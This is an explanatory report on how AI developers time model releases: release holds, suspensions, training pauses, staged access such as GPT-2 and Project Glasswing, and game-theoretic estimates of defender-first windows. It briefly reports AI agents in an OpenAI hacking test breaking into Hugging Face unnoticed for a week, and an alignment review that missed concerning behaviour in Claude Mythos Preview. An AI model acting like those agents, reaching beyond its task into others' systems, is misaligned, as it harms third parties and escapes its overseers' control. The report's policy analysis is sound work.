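# Controlling the Timing of AI Model Releases to Manage Risk

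## How AI models are released, and which dates can be controlled

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside the company use it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new versions several times a year, and some can do dangerous things that earlier versions could not, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software and using them to break in. One way to manage the danger is to control the timing of releases. A developer can hold back a new version until its safeguards are better, or let a few organisations use it well before everyone else, and a government can ask to examine it before release. The main alternative is to release the model and switch it off if something goes wrong.

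News coverage focuses on the date of general release, when a version becomes available to any customer who wants it. This comes fairly late in a model's life. Several earlier dates also matter for risk, and they are not always controlled by the same people.

### From training to retirement

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, is a useful example because the company documented its early development in some detail and then did not make it generally available. The model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learned from a very large amount of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text produced by other models. Post-training then shaped it into an assistant that behaves as Anthropic wants. Along the way, the engineers saved copies of the model at successive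 points, called "snapshots". They also had a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which is useful for finding out what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse. Up to this point, Anthropic alone decided whether to continue or stop.

Testing overlapped with training. Early signs suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review (a check on whether the model acts as its developers intend) before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed, and internal deployment (a developer's use of a model for its own work) began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who looked at hacking, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear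 weapons. Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment and made the decision itself.

Staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when its system card came out on April 7. Outsiders see less of this internal stage than of any later one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, concluded that governance of the practice appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that external oversight was still limited, although developers increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research. It also notes that new rules in California, New York and the European Union call for periodic private reports. Requiring reports does not in itself give regulators the power to stop internal use.

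During internal testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because the same skill can be used to repair software or attack it, Anthropic decided against general release and opened an early-access programme, Project Glasswing, in which only vetted organisations can use the model. These partners maintain important software infrastructure and may use the model only for cybersecurity. According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own written rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require the decision, so the company held the model back by choice.

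General release came in June with a successor model, which Anthropic released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners and had the relevant safeguards lifted. From this point, a government could intervene as well as the developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, within days, a US export-control order led the company to switch off both models from June 12 until July 1.

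Developers continue to update models after release. Anthropic had reached Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by November 9, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Each update requires another release decision, usually on a smaller scale. The last stage is retirement, a provider's planned and permanent withdrawal of an older version. The provider also sets that date, and customers who liked the old version have to switch to another.

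### Hosted models and open weights

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because it is a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and which customers use over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces and that determine how a model behaves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of release options ranging from closed to open. Nobody outside Google could interact with its Flamingo model. Midjourney's customers use its image generator only through the company's own interface. Customers could send requests to Claude 4 from their own software, and with GPT-5 they could also fine-tune the model (train it further for their own needs). Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are at the open end, and users can run them on their own machines.

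A developer loses control over the timing of access once people can download the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to match access to a model's capability, lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, revoke an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. These measures work because every request passes through the host's computers. A downloaded model is a file that runs without any contact with its developer, and a copy works as well as the original. If the developer deletes the official download page, new users have to look elsewhere, but existing copies keep running. Their owners can strip out the safety training, build the model into an autonomous agent, or pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

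*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) makes the same distinction, but says that developers of closed models can restrict or block access "in theory". The qualification is fair, because a developer has to notice misuse before it can act on it. Fortune (2026) reported that agents OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI did not know for a week.

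After a model's weights are openly released, the remaining controls are mostly in the hands of others. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points to the websites that distribute models and the firms that deploy them, which can check who their customers are and monitor what they do. Before release, the developer has far more options. It can offer the model in hosted form first, give the weights only to researchers, or publish smaller versions before the full one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. The release date is the last one the developer controls, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything done before it matters more because release can't be undone.

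Open weights also have benefits, so none of this makes them a mistake in general. *MAIAM* opposes them for the most capable systems but acknowledges that they allow private local use, independent audits, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few providers. Because the developer can't disable downloaded copies, users also keep access after a shutdown, including those who misuse the model.

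Theft can make a hosted model as hard to withdraw as an open one. If someone steals the weights, the stolen copy will run even if the provider closes every account.

### Delays, suspensions and pauses in training

The two levers that matter most for what follows are release holds and suspensions. In a release hold, a developer keeps a finished or nearly finished next version from general release until some condition is met. In a suspension, a provider switches off a model for some or all of its existing users. Customers can keep using the current version during a hold, though they miss an improvement. A suspension stops whatever they built on the model until they move it to another one, if another will do. The June suspension order did not cover Anthropic's other models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026), so moving to another model from the same company was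 at least possible.

A pause in training stops work on a model that does not exist yet or that the developer is still improving, and it takes nothing away from customers.

Press reports tend to run these together, and the news from Anthropic at the end of November 2026 is a good example. In an essay of November 30 its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down. He also disclosed three delays at his own company:

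- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model (frontier models being the most capable of their time) from November to January, and may extend the delay.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen a model's use for abuse.
- It limited staff use of one frontier model while it tested further and strengthened its monitoring.

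Rojas kept the three apart and noted that the models already on sale stayed on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also applied the six weeks to training. But Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a single six-week delay to the release of one model, even though Amodei, in the passage Johnson quotes, ties the release pause to better classifiers and gives it no date. The mix-up matters to anyone waiting for a model, because knowing that a pretraining run starts in January is little help in predicting when a finished model will go on sale.

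That summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including that of its Astra model, which had no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back some larger training runs for future versions until August 28, delayed Astra's release, and planned to give a small group of testers first access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. It had also temporarily stopped its models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards there had brought great cost and delays to frontier research.

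A pause in training often delays the release too. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) predicted such a delay on August 7, and an OpenAI spokesperson later told Fortune that the pause had set Astra back some weeks, after which the company took extra time for safety. A release hold does not delay training, and the developer's staff can keep using the model.

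It therefore matters which danger a developer has in mind. A release hold keeps a model from customers who might misuse it, but only partly addresses the risk that the model itself might act without authorisation, because the model is already in use inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, so delaying a public launch would not have stopped them. Decisions to pause training and to delay a release can also come close together. In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and the following week it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

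### What can change during a delay

A model does not become safer by sitting on a server. Whether a delay reduces risk depends on what people do in the meantime.

A delay gives the developer time to learn more about the model and improve its safeguards. A quick review may not be enough, judging by the case of Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of part of its system card, recounts that a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel during the 24-hour review and found no coherent misaligned goals. The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring. In OpenAI's own tests of safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests compare two models, not Astra before and after its delay, so it is hard to tell how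 much of the gain came from the extra weeks.

People outside the company can prepare if they have early access to the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release timing, relays a report that Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times the number found with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Those vulnerabilities stay fixed whichever model an attacker later uses. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, browser maintainers learn at most that there is a threat, and they cannot use the model to find the vulnerabilities they need to fix.

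Meanwhile, rivals and attackers may obtain a substitute, another model that can do the same task about as well. Each substitute makes withholding less useful, because adversaries who have it already have a similar capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that developers estimate this effect separately for each class of actor, because a well-funded group may have alternatives that a small one lacks. It also lists events that should prompt developers to reconsider a decision to withhold or release a model, including new foreign open-weight models and a large fall in the cost of running a model.

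Estimates of how fast substitutes arrive are partly guesswork. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind US ones. If that is right, a six-week hold could end before most substitutes appear, but a year-long hold probably could not. However, Amodei runs one of the competitors, and the gap for a particular skill, such as hacking, may be narrower or wider than the overall gap.

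In the table, limits on internal deployment have their own row, since a developer can impose them with or without a release hold.

| Lever | Who pulls it | What it stops | What it leaves running | Can it be reversed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaying general release | The developer, or a government with the legal power | Ordinary customers' use of the new version | Older versions, training, internal use, any early-access programme | Yes, by releasing the model; after an open-weight release nobody can return to waiting |
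| Suspending a running model | The provider, by its own choice or under a government order | Some or all users' access to a model they already have | The provider's other models, and any copy of the weights outside its control | Yes for a hosted model; Fable 5 came back after 19 days |
| Limiting internal deployment | The developer | Some or all of its staff's use of the model | Models already on sale, and usually training | Yes |
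| Pausing training | The developer | Work on a future or unfinished model | Everything already released, and often smaller-scale research | Yes, though the developer may not make up all the lost time |

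## Staged release: widening access step by step

In a staged release, a developer that is worried about a model widens access to it in steps, and tries to learn enough at each step to decide whether to take the next. This gives the developer an option between selling the model to everyone and keeping it from everyone.

In a staged release, a developer can start with a weaker model, either a smaller one or the full one behind filters that block dangerous work. It can also start with a small group of users, typically its own staff, then add outside testers, then chosen customers. It can delay some features. Two obvious candidates are fine-tuning, which customers can use to train away a model's refusals, and tool use, which lets a model run code or search the web. It can also limit how many requests a customer sends or how many of the customer's employees get an account.

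Developers would struggle to enforce limits on scaffolding (code that feeds a model its own results so that it can work through a long task alone), because customers who reach a model through their own software usually write the scaffolding too. Rate limits and monitoring at least make heavy use of scaffolding easier to notice.

A developer learns different things depending on how it limits a release. Giving vetted customers access can show how well the model does real work and how often its safeguards hinder honest users. Releasing a weaker version to the public shows how people try to abuse it. Adding one feature at a time makes it easier to tell which feature caused a problem.

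### GPT-2, one size at a time

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, describes the release. The company had built four sizes of the model and published the weights of each in turn: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with abuse. With the May model, it also published sample texts from all four sizes so that researchers could start building detectors for models they couldn't yet download.

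During those nine months, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate groups. It sorted possible abusers into three levels: people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. The team found people discussing misuse but almost nobody attempting it. The team thought press coverage of the launch had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. Participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method reveals little about the third level, because state-backed groups do not plan on public forums.

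Four outside research groups studied the model as partners, some using the larger versions before publication under a legal agreement. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories picked from the model's best output. Readers found stories from the 355-million model credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the two largest models, which was about the same as for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study that didn't hand-pick the stories found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on extremist writing, and the copies produced text consistent with the ideology. Misuse was therefore feasible, although the forum monitoring had not detected any.

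OpenAI then released the full model. Evidence about public misuse could only come from the smaller versions, so the decision was partly an extrapolation. The Cornell result made that extrapolation more reasonable, because the last increase in size seemed to add less than the one before.

The obvious objection at the time was that other people could build the same model, and students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student, Connor Leahy, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The Brown group published theirs, partly to show that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concede that once OpenAI had described the method and released a small version, motivated people could reproduce the larger ones regardless. They expected staging to hold back mainly people of low or middling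 skill. OpenAI also struggled to find out how far other replication efforts had got, which made it hard to judge how much withholding the larger versions delayed others. Because it was publishing the weights, it could not withdraw a version after releasing it.

### Keeping the model and sharing its use

Later work moved away from publishing weights in stages. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers keep the model and let people use it through a service the developer runs. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving safe ones available. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and prevent them from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane therefore preferred cloud services to software that runs on the user's own hardware.

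*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through an API (an interface for other software), downloadable, and fully open. It also describes a tension between reducing risk and concentrating power, because the more closely a developer controls access, the more it alone decides who benefits.

If a stage goes badly, the developer of a hosted model can return to the previous one. It can also keep different users at different stages indefinitely, as Anthropic did in 2026.

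### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised to cover as much as $100 million of the participants' usage and to donate $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It also said it would report publicly on the results within 90 days.

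The clearest results are the 271 Firefox bugs Mozilla fixed through its own collaboration with Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 21, 2026) reports that the fixes shipped in Firefox 150. Mozilla had earlier fixed 22 bugs in Firefox 148 using Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*.

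The model was probably not the only cause of the increase. PPC Land reports that Mozilla also used software that let the AI run code and reproduce a suspected bug, which filtered out false alarms before they reached a person. This matters a lot to the people fixing the bugs, because checking false reports takes time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew AI bug reports as plausible-looking rubbish that took little effort to produce and a lot to check. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* relays Mozilla's remark that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs, so the difference was how many the team found at once.

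Anthropic published its first results on May 22, in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these totals, because the industry conventionally keeps details private until users have had time to install a fix.

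According to the report, Anthropic had used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance's broader count is 1,596 reported findings across 281 projects, of which 97 were confirmed as patched. Anthropic says the number of patches is low partly because many reports were recent, some patches go unannounced, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Firms fixing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of a separate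 Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

The partners showed that finding flaws had become easy, but that there were now too few people to check and repair them. This was useful to learn before a wider release, because giving the model to many more people who look for bugs would not have solved that problem.

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications providers, would join the project once they met Anthropic's security requirements. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5 to partners who already had Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

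The early-access window lasted nine weeks, from the April announcement to the release of Fable 5. For hacking skills, early access has not really ended, because the public still gets only the filtered version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model.

Since then, Anthropic has widened access in smaller steps. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes one from August 21, which restricts the output. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code, and they receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. They can't give the model instructions of their own, so they can't ask it to write an attack. On October 6 the company introduced three levels of access for security work, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

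| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
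| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Members of Project Glasswing move to the third level. Applicants at every level have to confirm that they take certain security measures, such as replacing their account keys at least every seven days. The requirement makes sense because anyone who stole a partner's key would have that partner's access.

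OpenAI has also limited early access to selected users. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic scales global cybersecurity push with Project Glasswing expansion* reported that the company was testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security work, with chosen partners. OpenAI later planned a similar first stage for Astra's most advanced hacking functions.

### Deciding when to widen access

Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before a general release. In April it planned to test and improve new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk. On May 22 it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of models like Mythos. On June 2 it said it had yet to develop the necessary safeguards, and Fable 5 came out on June 9.

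The work may have been nearly finished when the company wrote the June post, or the standard may have been flexible. The three posts don't settle it, because none gives a test score or other measure that the safeguards had to reach. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company went from finding no safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

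If Anthropic had promised to wait until maintainers had patched most of the serious flaws it had reported, it would probably have had to wait well beyond June 9, because they had patched 75 of 530 as of late May. Making safeguards the condition allows a release while many flaws are still open. This is fine as long as the filters hold, but the unpatched flaws become a risk again if someone finds a way round them. Waiting for patches makes the date depend on overworked volunteers, some of whom may never get to the repairs.

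Developers' written safety policies do not help much here. *The Oracle's Gambit* observes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for whether to release a model but leave the timing open. Solaiman and colleagues on the GPT-2 team found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication and called for a principled way of doing so.

Before each stage, a developer could at least write down what it wants to learn and what result would let it continue. For a model that is good at hacking, useful measures would include the share of serious reported flaws that people have fixed, how often outside testers get past the filters, and how often the filters block legitimate work. The developer should also decide what would make it go back a stage, such as a partner leaking access. Publishing these conditions would make it harder to relax them later in response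 to a competitor's release.

### What a small first stage can miss

A developer learns little from a staged release when the new model is only slightly better than the last, as most new versions are. Outside users could already do most of the same things with the old model, and the developer has records of what they tried. If the developer also tests its models thoroughly and blocks misuse well, another stage adds little except delay.

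This seems right for small improvements, but developers can't always tell beforehand which ones are small. Mozilla's count rose from 22 to 271 within a few months. Version numbers are also a poor guide. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, so a minor update roughly halved the share the model missed. OpenAI had good grounds for thinking that its last GPT-2 step was modest, since outside researchers had compared the two largest models before the largest was released. It would be reasonable to skip the early stage when tests show little change, and to keep it when they show a jump or when the developer doesn't trust its tests.

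Vetted users are also a poor guide to how the public will misuse a model. A bank's security team has no reason to trick the model into helping with fraud. Anthropic could learn from Project Glasswing how many reported flaws were real, but much less about how people would attack the filters on Fable 5.

Developers can partly remedy this by having a partner act as an abuser would, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2, or by trying their filters on a weaker public model first, as Anthropic planned. Anthropic seems to have done this with Opus 4.7, since that is the earliest model covered by the programme that relaxes the filters for security professionals. But determined attackers may not bother with a weaker model, so filters that hold there could still fail on a stronger one. General release is therefore also a test, and the developer should watch usage especially closely in the first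 weeks. Restricting outputs, as Anthropic did in August, avoids part of the problem by giving users less to misuse.

### Who gets in early

The eleven organisations that launched Project Glasswing with Anthropic are all American, and most are very large companies. Some sell security products, so early access may give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that private sharing of models could disadvantage researchers with few resources and that commercial sharing could create conflicts of interest.

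Starting with such firms helps people outside the programme, since a repair to Windows, Firefox or the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic estimated that for most of the organisations joining in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small group is also easier to secure because, as Solaiman and colleagues noted, each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

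These reasons justify choosing organisations whose software many others use, whatever their size. A volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source library has as good a claim to access as a bank, but may lack the time to act on what the model finds, so access alone won't help much. Anthropic's donations and its $35 million in credits for open-source security, announced in August, help somewhat, but credits pay for computing and, judging by the May figures, the main shortage seems to be people. Organisations that only run software, such as small hospitals, depend on their suppliers for patches and on their own staff to install them.

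Access has widened since April. Individuals can now apply for the first level. Analytics Insight reported that the foreign members of Project Glasswing included Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Established firms still have an advantage at the higher levels. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof has to show at least a year of business registration, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work.

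Nationality is harder to deal with. When the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for "a set of US organizations". The company also reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest level, with the US government. A European grid operator that wants this level therefore needs a foreign government's involvement, even if its own regulator has approved the work. Anthropic says most critical infrastructure operators don't need it for defence, which limits the harm. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might eventually run large security projects like this one. If that body also chose the participants, a developer would no longer decide which of its customers and competitors get a head start, but a body under US law would still have to follow US export rules.

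## How long an early-access window should last

A developer that gives selected organisations early access to a model has to decide when to release it to everyone else. If early access is meant to let these organisations repair software before likely attackers can use the model to exploit its flaws, the period is a defender-first window. Defenders need enough time to finish the repairs, but if the window is too long, honest customers go without a better model, and attackers may find another that works as well.

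Several researchers have tried to calculate the best length. Their answers range from no window to almost two years, mainly because the researchers make different assumptions about how fast each side moves and what is lost by waiting.

### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers had a similar problem long before language models. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software can report it privately and publish the details later. Waiting protects users while the company writes a patch. But a company that faces no deadline has little reason to hurry, and somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime.

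Arora, Telang and Xu modelled how long to wait before disclosing a software vulnerability in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). As *The Oracle's Gambit* summarises their model, a coordinator sets the deadline and the company decides when to patch. The best deadline for society gives the company enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make it act. The usual deadline in the industry is now 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

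This works only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the company patches it before others rediscover it, and users install the patch before attackers can work out from it how to exploit the flaw. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. Turning a patch into an attack used to take days or weeks, and *The Oracle's Gambit* cites evidence that it now takes hours.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a defender-first window for an AI model has much the same structure. The danger is that attackers get hold of a substitute model before the early users have deployed protection, just as they might rediscover a single flaw before one company ships its patch. The AI case is harder because the general release of a model that is good at hacking makes flaws easier to find in everyone's software at once, including software whose makers never had early access, whereas publishing a flaw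 affects the users of one product, whose maker has had a warning.

### A race between patches and exploits

*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Christoph Landolt and three colleagues, treats the window as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer first commits to a window length, and the other two then respond as well as they can (economists call this a Stackelberg game). The defender gets the new AI model at once, while the attacker has only the previous one until the window closes. The developer can also release the new model to both immediately or withhold it from both.

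In each week-long round of the game, a player can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and the average wait for it is one divided by that chance. The paper estimates these chances for several AI models, so it is easy to work out how long each side needs, on average, for a single flaw:

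| Who has which model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch | Who is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up, but the attacker gains more because it has fewer steps to complete and the largest estimated improvement was in writing exploits. Giving the model only to the defender puts the defender ahead. The paper's main result is that the gap in capability between the two sides' models matters more than the level of capability they share.

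The full game, which also includes installation and the attacker's second route, leads to the same conclusion. Landolt and colleagues count one week's attack on one completely unpatched flaw as one unit of loss, and add a small amount for the defender's effort. When both sides move together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses hardly change, going from 13.8 units to 13.2. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the losses fall to 9.5 and the frequency of attacks to 0.26. Withholding the model from both sides does not give the defender this advantage.

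The researchers then solved the game for four successive upgrades, 150 times each with slightly different capability estimates and a single flaw to fight over:

| Upgrade | Trials in which some window was best | Median best window | Average cut in attacks compared with immediate release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini to Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
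| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

With two flaws instead of one, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, or 168 days.

These lengths are much less certain than they look. The window doubled when a second flaw was added because each player can take only one step a week. Landolt and colleagues never used more than three flaws because the calculation grows too quickly, but the partners in Project Glasswing had thousands to deal with. The researchers also had to choose the penalty for delay. They had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and settled on a twentieth of a unit per week. For Mythos Preview, having a window remained best across the penalties they examined, but the best length changed with the penalty.

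The capability estimates come from the language model GPT-5.1 playing a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, so they are not measurements either. The simulated experts read benchmark results and system cards, then estimated the weekly chance of success for each step. The percentages in the table show how often the answer stayed the same when the researchers varied those estimates by about as much as the experts disagreed. The true uncertainty is likely to be larger, because five copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes.

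The game is more useful for showing where extra effort would help. Testing and writing patches affected the defender's losses more than anything else, including the attacker's skills. Fast installation also matters, because the attacker's second route would disappear if users installed every patch within about two weeks. A developer could therefore get more protection from the same window by paying people to test patches, which is consistent with the shortage of maintainers that Project Glasswing ran into.

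The first evidence from a real early-access window is encouraging but incomplete. Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the large firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and fixed them no more slowly than before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. But the number exploited did not change, and Mosk could not see whether users had installed the patches.

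### Who a restriction delays

In Landolt's game, the attacker can use only the old model until the developer releases the new one. Real attackers may be able to steal the new model, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a foreign developer to publish something similar. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, starts from these other routes.

Commey asks how long different groups take to get an adequate substitute while the developer restricts access to a model. If sophisticated attackers get one faster than ordinary defenders, the restriction delays the defenders more. His baseline assumes that attackers wait just over a year on average (a rate of 0.95 a year) and defenders about 17 months (0.70 a year). After one year of restriction, a sophisticated attacker would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender 50%. Releasing the model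 to everyone on the first day would therefore have raised the attacker's chance of having the model or a substitute at one year by 39 percentage points, and the defender's by 50.

The result depends on which group finds substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find them slowly (0.2 a year) and defenders quickly (1.5 a year), so release adds almost four times as much capability to the attackers. He does not claim to know which example is closer to the truth, and he lists the time each group needs among the things nobody has measured.

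A third group, opportunistic attackers, would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one. A restriction works well against them, so it can be worth having even if it leaves defenders behind the best-equipped attackers, provided that opportunistic misuse would do enough harm.

Defenders who have access to a model can't always use it for their work. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with leading hosted models. The models' filters blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers.

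To weigh all this up, Commey compares four policies:

- permanent controlled access;
- a defender-first window followed by publication of the weights with safeguards;
- immediate publication with safeguards;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

In his baseline, a window of 1.72 years performs best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. He warns against treating that length as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

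The window is so long partly because, besides giving defenders a head start, it keeps out the opportunists and delays the lasting harm from weights that nobody can recall. Landolt and colleagues leave out the last two benefits. Both would be smaller for a hosted model with good filters, such as Fable 5, so Commey's baseline is little help in judging how long Anthropic should have waited in 2026.

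The best option changes with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44%, the early-access window in 31%, permanent control in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control, for example, was best in 8% of cases when the ranges of values were narrower and in 32% when they were wider.

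### A worked example

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a window produces a real head start, which means that defenders deploy protection before attackers get a substitute and before the window closes. Suppose that protection arrives at a constant rate μ (so that the average wait is 1/μ years) and the attacker's substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance that neither has arrived by time t is e^(−(μ+λ)t). Multiplying this by μ gives the rate at which protection arrives first at that moment, and adding up over a window of length τ gives

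P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

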